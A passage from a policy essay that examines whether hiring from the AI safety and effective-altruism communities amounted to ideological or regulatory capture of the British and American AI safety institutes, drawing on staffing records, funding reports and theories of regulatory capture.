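| US | Elizabeth Kelly | Director, 2024–2025 | White House |
| US | Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer, 2024 | NIST |
| US | Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, 2024 | Alignment Research Center, and earlier OpenAI |
| US | Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer, 2024 | Economic Development Administration |
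| US | Adam Russell | Chief vision officer, 2024 | University of Southern California |
| US | Rob Reich | Senior adviser, 2024 | Stanford University |
| US | Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement, 2024 | White House |
| US | Collin Burns | Director for a few days, April 2026 | Anthropic, and earlier OpenAI |
| US | Chris Fall | Director, April–July 2026 | MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation |
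| US | Arvind Raman | Acting director, from July 2026 | Purdue University, then head of NIST |

Five of these 19 people had worked for a leading AI company, including four of the six in the most senior scientific or technical jobs (Leung, Gal, Irving, Summerfield, Tabassi and Christiano). Those four had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The seven directors had very different careers, and only Burns came from an AI company. Ilott had set up the government's COVID strategy team and negotiated over Brexit, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted his arrival as a sign of the institute's focus on national security. In Washington, Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *Trump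 Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Raman, whose research interests include atomic force microscopy, had been dean of engineering at Purdue, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

A critic can reasonably say that the technical posts matter more because the people in them design the tests, but a defender can reply that directors control budgets and answer to ministers.

The American team of April 2024 had as much experience in the social sciences as in machine learning, so it supports the charge of ideological capture less than the attention paid to Christiano might suggest. His appointment drew objections, and he had real influence because NIST gave him the job of designing and running tests of frontier models. But his colleagues included Russell, an anthropologist who had managed research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies, and Reich, a political scientist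 who was to lead the institute's work with civil society. Another colleague, Latonero, specialised in the social effects of new technology and had advised the UN's human rights office.

Some entries could go under another heading. De Zoete helped set up the institute he now directs and advised a Conservative prime minister on AI until July 2024, then joined an AI governance programme at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* page. He could count as either a political adviser or a member of the safety community. Konstantin Sietzy, a deputy director who once ran the British institute's recruitment, is just as hard to classify. He spent nearly ten years at the consultancy McKinsey working on health security and pandemic preparedness, and he sits on the boards of nonprofits in AI security and global health, according to AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*.

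The table also leaves out nearly everybody who runs the tests, and whoever led the American centre between Kelly's departure in early 2025 and April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *About* page does not show how many of the technical staff came from companies, universities or nonprofit laboratories. The Commission's list gives the names and job titles of 15 appointees but not their previous employers. It excludes people paid below the threshold and those whose names are withheld for confidentiality. Critics would have a much stronger case than the table gives them if most of the technical staff came from two companies and a few linked nonprofits, and a weaker one if most came from universities and security firms. The institute could settle the question by publishing an annual count of recruits by last employer, without naming anyone.

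Many of the leaders have already left. By November 2026 the British careers page described both Irving and Gal as former staff. Irving was moving back to California to start an alignment research nonprofit and planned to keep advising the institute. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution alongside her role as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser who helped create the institute, had left in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

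Others went back into government. Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Ilott now leads the government's AI Taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. In the United States, Kelly moved from the White House to the institute and then to Anthropic, a company the institute evaluates. This is a clear case of the revolving door, although her earlier career was in economic policy, not AI safety.

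### Bodies that drew on other people

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, many of them set up with British help. Several of those governments gave the work to an existing institution, so they began with that institution's staff. Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, led by Lam Kwok-Yan, a cybersecurity professor. South Korea put its institute inside a state electronics and telecommunications laboratory and appointed Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security. Japan's institute belongs to a government information-technology agency, and its first head, Akiko Murakami, had worked at IBM and an insurance company. None of these three leaders came from a frontier AI company or a safety nonprofit.

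The early work of the Japanese and Singaporean institutes differed from that of the British institute, whose remit excludes bias. Japan's first guide to evaluation, published in September 2024, covered fairness, privacy, misinformation and explainability as well as dangerous uses. Singapore has led joint exercises with other countries to test models in several languages.

The agenda could easily have determined the staff, rather than the other way round. A government worried about whether people can trust everyday AI products has good reason to choose a digital trust centre. Language also affects the agenda, because a model whose safeguards work in English may fail in Malay or Korean, and American companies have less reason to check. The institutes also differ in access and money. A body without the British institute's early access to models such as Mythos can do little work on unreleased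 ones, whoever its staff are.

The European Union's AI Office is part of a regulator, the European Commission, and its first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a career Commission official. Yet the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These risks are close to the British agenda, although the office has a different legal basis and hiring rules.

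The two bodies had people in common, so their similarity is not good evidence that staffing matters little. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the British institute's advisory board, chaired one of the groups that drafted the European code. Sietzy briefly helped the AI Office set up its safety unit before he joined the institute in London. Experts in different places may have reached the same view from the same evidence, or a small group of people may have carried their priorities from one body to another.

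Almost all of the American centre's leaders have changed since 2024, and its mandate now emphasises demonstrable risks and foreign systems. Because the same administration changed both the people and the mandate, the centre's record is not enough to separate their effects. A better test would be a body whose scientists changed while its remit, budget and access stayed the same. Britain may provide such a test if the successors to Irving and Gal come from somewhere other than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

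## The case that the hiring was ideological capture

Critics who say one movement took over government AI testing make an argument with five steps. People who believe advanced AI could destroy humanity belong to the same social circles. A few rich donors who share that belief pay for their research and sometimes their salaries. The donors, the researchers and the founders of AI companies know each other well, and a few have lived together or married. Members of this group then take government posts or advise the people who hold them. Finally, public bodies focus on testing for catastrophe and neglect the harm that AI is already doing. If all five steps are true, a private group has chosen what the state measures without giving voters a say.

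Critics have mostly argued for parts of this chain rather than the whole. Between October 2023 and March 2024, while the two institutes were hiring their early staff, journalists supplied much of the evidence for the first four links. The last link has the least evidence, and without it the others show only that the people involved knew each other.

### Donors, friends and fellows

The funding is the best-documented part of the case. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government, and let its chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend it. It then gave another $10.5 million on the same terms. Both grants came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI, although Matheny used part of the second for a graduate school and a research centre on China. Open Philanthropy had already given $97 million to the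 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Matheny was the founding director.

Bordelon (2023), in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that in 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's funds come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were at work. The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. A fellow in a fourth senator's office had come directly from OpenAI.

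Bordelon also described personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and used to share a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Moskovitz was an early investor. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the RAND gifts, sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just joined the trust that oversees the company.

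Open Philanthropy objected to the conclusions drawn from these facts. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said it also funded people who did not share its worries about catastrophe, and called the idea of a financial motive misguided. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). These are good answers to a charge of profiteering, but not to one of ideological capture, because people who make that charge already assume the donors act out of conviction.

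It is less clear whether the fellows share that conviction. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The source of a fellow's salary is therefore not always a guide to the fellow's opinions.

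Showing that a fellow changed a policy is harder still. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp cite one case as proof of a direct channel of influence. The fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of the senators leading the Senate's work on AI. But the majority leader chose Heinrich for that role, and Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff. The case shows that Katz had access, but to show influence, a critic would need to find a position that Heinrich took because of him.

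These examples also come from Congress and the think tanks, not the evaluation bodies. The American institute did not exist when Bordelon's article appeared. Bordelon asserted that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated the British government's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but did not name any of them.

### The British taskforce

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* names four people connected with the taskforce in 2023. It presents an investigation of them by The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit.

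Two of the cases concern effective altruism. David Krueger, one of only two "expert researchers" on the taskforce's list, had received about $2.3 million from organisations linked to the movement. He had also helped obtain a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research centre in Montreal. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director. It is reasonable to check connections like these for conflicts of interest. The Citizens asked the responsible department whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and the department did not reply. The taskforce had said only that appointments would follow the department's normal policy.

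The other two cases concern ties to industry. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, had co-founded an investment firm that raised money from two founders of DeepMind. Bengio's centre had received $10 million from Google since 2016. A critic could use these facts to argue that companies had too much influence, but they are not evidence that effective altruists did.

The article's weakest passage relies on guilt by association with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and later went to prison for fraud. Christiano was a director of Ought, a nonprofit that received $5 million from an FTX fund in 2022. People can fairly disagree about whether Ought should have returned the money, but the grant is no evidence of how Christiano would test an AI model.

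### Who wrote the executive order

Defenders of the American institute's agenda reply that an elected president set it. In his executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told NIST and the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other tasks, so the institute needed people who took those risks seriously.

The critics reasonably answer that the network had helped write the order. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. They had worked especially on section 4, which covers NIST's safety standards and requires developers to report how they train and test powerful models. Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had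 made to a Senate panel about six weeks earlier.

RAND described its role as providing initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes its spokesman as saying, in effect, that RAND exists to do research and share it. But Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reports that some RAND employees worried the organization had become a means of putting the movement's ideas into policy.

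RAND's involvement is established, but its extent is disputed. The claim that Open Philanthropy's money shaped the order is a fairly weak inference. Matheny and Alstott had worked in the Biden White House before the 2023 gifts, so they already had the contacts and probably the opinions. As the Washington Examiner acknowledged, donors often choose people who already agree with them. Even so, the money can give those people more time and staff than their opponents have.

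A better test of how much the agenda depended on this network is what happened when its opponents took over. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Yet the renamed centre still works mainly on cyber, biological and chemical risks. By May 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a new frontier model had made officials reconsider their earlier dismissal of AI safety. People who disliked effective altruism thus arrived at much of the same list of risks. However, the centre's current mandate does not name loss of control as a priority, so that part of the agenda may have depended on a particular group of believers.

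### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including the Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST. They said that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2023). The worry was that researchers who mostly cite and review each other can become confident in a result that no outsider has tried to refute. The members added that the field disagreed about its own scope and definitions.

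The members also objected to how NIST planned to spend its money. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports, citing Lucas's spokeswoman, that NIST officials told committee staff on 2 November about planned research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. The officials did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November, or when they briefed congressional staff on 11 December. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

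The letter named neither group. Two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one of them, and neither NIST nor the committee confirmed it. Readers cannot assess those sources, whereas the complaint about procedure came from named officials.

RAND contested one detail, a footnote in which the members listed its report on AI and biological weapons as research that had not gone through academic peer review. In a later version of the Politico article, RAND's spokeswoman said the report had passed the organisation's usual quality checks, which include peer review. Both statements can be true, because a review that RAND arranges for its own report differs from review by an independent journal.

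The letter is the critics' most authoritative evidence, but it concerns grants and research methods, not NIST's staff. Its signatories also didn't want to close the institute. Two months later Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, both signatories, led a request for an extra $10 million for it, and Lofgren joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). In June 2026 the committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law, Roll Call (2026) reported.

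### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Christiano to the AI Safety Institute, fearing that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. The report relied on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. VentureBeat did not say whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people had made the threat. One source said the agency had rushed the hire through, and the article also relayed a claim that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had chosen Christiano herself.

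No NIST employee appears to have publicly resigned over Christiano's appointment, though the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing and someone may have left quietly. The prominent departures came much later. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, and Elizabeth Kelly announced her departure that February, as Fortune (2025) reported. Locascio had publicly welcomed Christiano and his colleagues in April 2024, saying she expected them to help establish the measurement science for safe AI.

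Christiano had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover that kills most people at 10 to 20%, and the overall chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at nearer 50%. He also described such figures as guesses that often changed. These personal forecasts would understandably trouble scientists at an agency known for careful measurement, but nobody produced a test that Christiano had distorted to fit them.

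His technical record was strong. At OpenAI he had led the language model alignment team and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method became a standard part of making chatbots. He had then founded the nonprofit whose team tested GPT-4 for autonomy, work close to the job NIST wanted him to do.

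Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the tasks in the executive order, including those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This was generous, since he was a computer scientist, not a biologist or chemist. He knew how to find out what a model can do, but would have needed specialists to judge how dangerous its answers were.

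Kaushik's full verdict was mixed. He wrote on X that a quick appointment deserved celebration because the order's deadlines were tight. He also understood the scientists' apprehension, since NIST had a tradition of well-grounded measurement and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove out the agency's best scientists. His support depended on NIST keeping the staff and methods that made its results credible.

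Some critics thought the argument about Christiano missed the larger problem. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had written in *"AI safety" is AI hype* (2024) that AI safety was dangerously distracting policymakers. When NIST confirmed the appointment, she blamed the executive order for directing the agency to worry about fantasies in the first place. She was right about the order of events, because the government had chosen the agenda before it chose Christiano. His arrival therefore cannot explain why the institute studied catastrophic risks, though it could explain how it studied them.

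### What the critics want instead

Conservative critics mostly want less regulation. Paul Winfree, a former Trump White House official, argued in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* that Congress had never authorised the institute and should refuse to do so. He complained of Christiano's "apocalyptic thinking", objected to the anthropologists and other academics on the staff, and called the industry's campaign to make the institute permanent classic regulatory capture. Winfree may have been right about the missing legislation, which the 2026 bill would supply. But a team of technology insiders, left-wing academics and anthropologists is poor evidence that a single movement had taken over.

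Cruz made a narrower point in a July 2024 letter to Raimondo, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and they had finished all those due within 180 days after hiring only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that outside organisations had supplied the rest of the staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and noted that agencies do not have to report such assignments to the government's personnel office. He asked the Commerce Department for the names, offices and duties of everyone it had borrowed. The request was reasonable, and the department had not answered his staff's earlier enquiries.

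Cruz's conclusions went further than his evidence. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he accused the administration of using the act to bring in employees of big technology companies, but the act does not let companies lend staff. In his letter to RAND, he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was a separate funder. Its main donor had invested in one of the companies, and it had made a grant to the other. Cruz named Christiano only in a footnote, and only for having worked at OpenAI.

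While working in the White House, Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan on loan from CSET under the act. Buchanan became a leading architect of the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. Georgetown continued to pay him, but the Washington Examiner found that the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, bore the cost. Buchanan said he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

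In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to examine whether the Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as a foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*. The centre is a British nonprofit that did research with the UK institute. Cruz said it seemed to have helped shape NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of frontier models. The draft does cite the centre several times, but the influence is Cruz's inference, since NIST could have cited the work because it was useful. He also accused the centre of pursuing "left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, though other critics accuse the safety community of ignoring those problems.

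David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the broadest charge. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors. Sacks added that 83% of people polled in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll does not show that donors caused this difference, and Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. The $1 billion is also an estimate for a whole field, most of which has nothing to do with staffing a government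 laboratory.

For such critics, one obvious remedy is to keep out people with the wrong connections. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns in April 2026, an official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed the decision to his ties to Anthropic.

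Researchers who study the present harms of AI also want more regulation, but aimed at different problems. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also feared that licences for advanced AI, which some in the network favoured, would entrench the few companies able to meet the requirements. Levine replied that such rules would burden those companies most and spare smaller competitors. Each could be right about a different rule, because a high threshold would exempt small firms at first but might stop them from growing.

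Müller and Spielkamp make a philosophical version of this criticism. They object to the use of expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose that human extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. A project that cut the risk by one in 100,000 would then count as saving 10 million people, more than almost any programme for people alive today could claim. Yet the probability is a guess, and the calculation gives no special weight to rights or dignity. An evaluator who reasoned this way would nearly always put preventing catastrophe first, and would regard that choice as neutral arithmetic.

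The argument is serious against strong forms of longtermism, but less effective against the institutes' work on weapons and cyberattacks, which anyone can justify by the danger to people alive today. RAND's spokesman said that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought this unrealistic, because Congress gives a technology only brief attention and may act just once. Testing laboratories have a similar constraint, since an engineer building a cyber range cannot audit a welfare algorithm at the same time. These critics can point to a choice of priorities they consider wrong, but they have not shown that evaluators imposed it on unwilling ministers.

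The measurement scientists' objection is about method and does not depend on anyone's motives. An AI policy specialist told Politico anonymously that researchers on existential risk used no benchmarks and did not meet the standards of measurement science. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded the AI nonprofit Humane Intelligence, saw in the House letter a growing awareness of "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language". A critic can ask whether a test measures what the evaluators say it does, and whether a sceptical colleague could repeat it, without knowing what the evaluators believe about extinction. NIST could keep Christiano in the job and still meet most of these demands by opening its grants to competition, publishing its methods and inviting outsiders to challenge them.

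## How an expert's background can bias an agency

The modern theory of capture was originally about money rather than belief. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. Suppose a rule that keeps out competitors is worth $10 million a year to each of five firms and costs each of 50 million consumers a dollar. The firms have a strong reason to lobby, fund election campaigns and offer officials future jobs, the methods ProMarket (2021) lists in its account of the theory. Few consumers would oppose the rule to save a dollar. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now closely associate it with the idea. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first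 among the article's weaknesses.

Stigler's theory partly fits the AI safety community, because a few donors and several hundred worried researchers are much easier to organise than the general public. But the firms Stigler described wanted profit, whereas most donors to AI safety give money away. A small group that campaigns against a rare disaster may also be seeking something that would benefit everyone but that nobody else has organised to demand. The theory can help explain why such a group gets its way, but it can't show whether the public loses as a result.

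Stigler also thought that researchers could work out what a regulation was for by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss reject that inference in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Almost any public decision benefits somebody, so an investigator who looks for winners will find some. By Stigler's reasoning, a testing programme that pleased the safety community would be evidence that the safety community had arranged it.

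### What would prove capture

Carpenter, a political scientist, and Moss, a historian of economic policy, define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. They add that the industry must cause this through its own "intent and action", because a regulation that suits an industry may also suit the public, or result from a mistake.

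Some scholars think people diagnose capture far too often. Some well-known evidence of capture justifies suspicion but doesn't prove it. In 1892 a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had set up a federal railway regulator, because the regulator would in time come round to the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

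The evidence for another famous case of regulatory capture is weaker. In 1927 American regulators declined to widen the band of frequencies for radio broadcasting, and later writers blamed broadcasters who wanted to keep out competitors. According to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Moss and a co-author checked the record and found that engineers, manufacturers and amateur operators had also opposed the expansion, and that some of its strongest supporters were broadcasters.

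Carpenter's chapter develops a three-part standard of proof for capture. Anyone alleging capture must first define the public interest clearly enough for others to dispute the definition and perhaps refute it. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards a particular group's. Finally, they must show that the group deliberately worked for the change and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Allegations most often lack this last part, and many critics offer a motive instead.

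Hardly any case meets the whole standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, probably comes closest, but they call the proof elusive even there. They accept that such a strict test will miss some real capture. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, prefers a less strict test, which presumes capture when an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated companies propose. This test would identify more cases, but it works badly in a small technical field, where an agency and an outside group with the same training will often agree for the same reasons.

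Wallach has a different worry, that critics can end an argument by calling an agency captured. They can then dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of special interests, without explaining why the policy is wrong. Requiring critics to give an account of the public interest is the best protection against this, because they must then say what the agency should have done instead.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when an interest group's influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. They call it strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the whole arrangement. A testing body could therefore be biased and still be worth keeping.

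The definition refers to a regulated industry, but Carpenter and Moss say that unions or activists could also capture an agency, because they may value safety or the environment more than the public does. In one passage, however, they say capture requires the industry to push regulation "actively and knowingly" away from the public interest. Read literally, that would rule out capture by sincere activists, who believe they are serving the public. The three-part standard is more useful because it requires only that the group deliberately pursued the policy change, which a movement could do with the best of motives.

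### Influence without bribes

Kwak (2014), a law professor, asked in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the 2008 crash. He thought the prospect of well-paid jobs explained only part of it. He attributed the rest to "cultural capture", in which officials can come to favour an industry through unstated assumptions they share with it, and he described three ways this can happen.

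An expert's background can bias an agency through group identity. People trust those they see as members of their own group, even when the group means very little. Researchers found that Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. Kwak tells of a bank executive in 2010 who introduced himself to a man he took for a visitor from the new consumer protection bureau. The man, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

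People also defer to those they look up to, whether or not the prestige has anything to do with the question. In one experiment, researchers named some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Officials who could not follow the bankers' mathematics had to decide whom to believe, and the bankers had wealth, glamour and Nobel prize-winners' endorsement of some of the theories they relied on.

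The third channel is relationships, because it is harder to disappoint someone you will meet again next week. A study of supermarket cashiers found that their speed depended on the speed of the colleague behind them, who could watch them work, but only if the two often shared shifts. An official who does not want to work for a bank can still feel this pressure.

Kwak admits that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. People have several reasons for what they believe, some of them good. Economists had serious arguments for deregulating finance, and an official who accepted them may simply have found them convincing. Cultural capture may also be harder to undo than bribery, because a corrupt official would switch sides for a better offer, while someone who adopted an idea partly for its prestige probably does not realize that prestige played a part.

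Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to this kind of influence as to any other: they count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit. Kwak accepts that some of what he describes does not meet that standard. His theory is more useful for deciding where to look for bias than for proving that an agency served the wrong people.

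### From an industry to a movement

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when officials resemble the people they deal with and know many of them socially, when the industry has high status and an attractive social purpose, and when the issues are technical. Most of this is true of the AI safety community, whose social purpose is easier to admire than a bank's. Its status has varied, though. In 2023 famous computer scientists supported it, which would have impressed many officials, but in 2025 a link to effective altruism could be a liability in Washington.

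The closest parallel in Kwak's chapter is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which some critics accuse of being captured by environmental groups. People who apply to work there probably already have strong views about the environment. But protecting the environment is the agency's job, and few people would want it to hire staff who did not care. Shared beliefs become a problem when the movement's goals differ from the law's and the staff follow the movement. Similarly, someone who worries about AI-assisted weapons is a natural choice to test for them. The risk of bias is greater where the remit leaves a choice open and evaluators make it based on their own beliefs.

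The bank regulators Kwak describes came to share the industry's outlook partly through contact with it, while many AI evaluators held their views long before they entered government. Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, models capture as an industry paying to change an official's own preferences. A researcher who has held the same opinion for ten years has not changed in that way. Any bias in such a case comes from selection, so the person to scrutinize is whoever chose the researcher. Cultural capture would better explain how civil servants and ministers who started with no opinion on AI catastrophe adopted their new colleagues' view.

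An evaluator may also have old friends at both an AI company and a nonprofit that wants the company to stop. Kwak's channels would then influence the evaluator in opposite directions, and no one could tell from a list of friends which influence is stronger.

### When only the companies understand the product

An agency that avoids hiring insiders risks having too little expertise. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper on technology regulation, regulators need knowledge that is scattered across an industry, slow to gather and quickly outdated. Firms will offer this knowledge, but self-interest will influence what they say. An agency without its own expertise can defer to the companies, make rules without knowing their effects, or leave the activity unregulated.

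McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, examined this problem through the reforms that followed the 2008 crash. Some reformers wanted to break up the big banks, and others wanted the government to keep out. The middle position, which largely won, was to leave the industry's structure in place and give regulators more capacity to watch it, but this works only if they can acquire that capacity.

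McCarty, a political scientist, modeled this formally in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm knows what different policies would lead to, but the agency does not. The firm also decides how much effort to put into regulating itself, and the agency can learn only by monitoring those efforts. McCarty finds that as the subject becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants.

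A simpler calculation than McCarty's shows why. Suppose an agency's loss is the square of its error, and a rule it wrote by itself would typically miss the target by 4 units, a loss of 16. It would be better off accepting a rule from the firm that it knew would miss by 3 units, a loss of 9. If the subject gets harder and the agency's typical error doubles to 8, the firm can insist on a rule that is almost 8 units off and the agency should still accept it. This can happen without bribery, and even if the official dislikes the firm.

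McCarty also finds that a firm puts less into self-regulation when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will exploit the results. This leaves the agency with less to learn from. Wallach, summarising the 2013 version of McCarty's work, writes that firms earn "expertise rents", meaning better terms because of what they know, and that a legislature might end up preferring an agency sympathetic to the firms it regulates. Voluntary AI testing has a similar weakness because it depends on developers' goodwill.

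Wallach doubts the theoretical model's assumptions that enough spending will buy accurate knowledge and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The second assumption is wrong for frontier AI developers, who have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. Outside specialists, such as biologists, can therefore supply some of the missing expertise.

### How hiring an insider can weaken a group

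McCarty's agency cannot recruit from the firm. *Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) studies an agency that can, and finds that hiring a group's expert may reduce the group's influence. One of its examples is healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website that crashed on its first day in 2013. President Obama turned to a chief technology officer who had come from the technology industry, although Obama disagreed with the industry about privacy and regulation.

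The model has an agency, an interest group and an expert who works for the group and fully shares its views. Each policy has a position, which the agency and the group disagree about, and a quality, which all three value. The group offers the agency a well-made policy in return for a position nearer its own, and the agency accepts if it could not do better by itself. Before the group makes its offer, the expert decides whether to move to the agency. If she does, quality becomes easier for the agency to produce and may become harder for the group. Hübert and colleagues assume that she cannot change the agency's aims and gains no money or career advantage from the move.

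In this example, the agency's preferred position is 0 and the group's is 3. Each side's payoff is the policy's quality, minus the square of the policy's distance from that side's preferred position, minus any costs. The cost figures come from one of the paper's illustrations.

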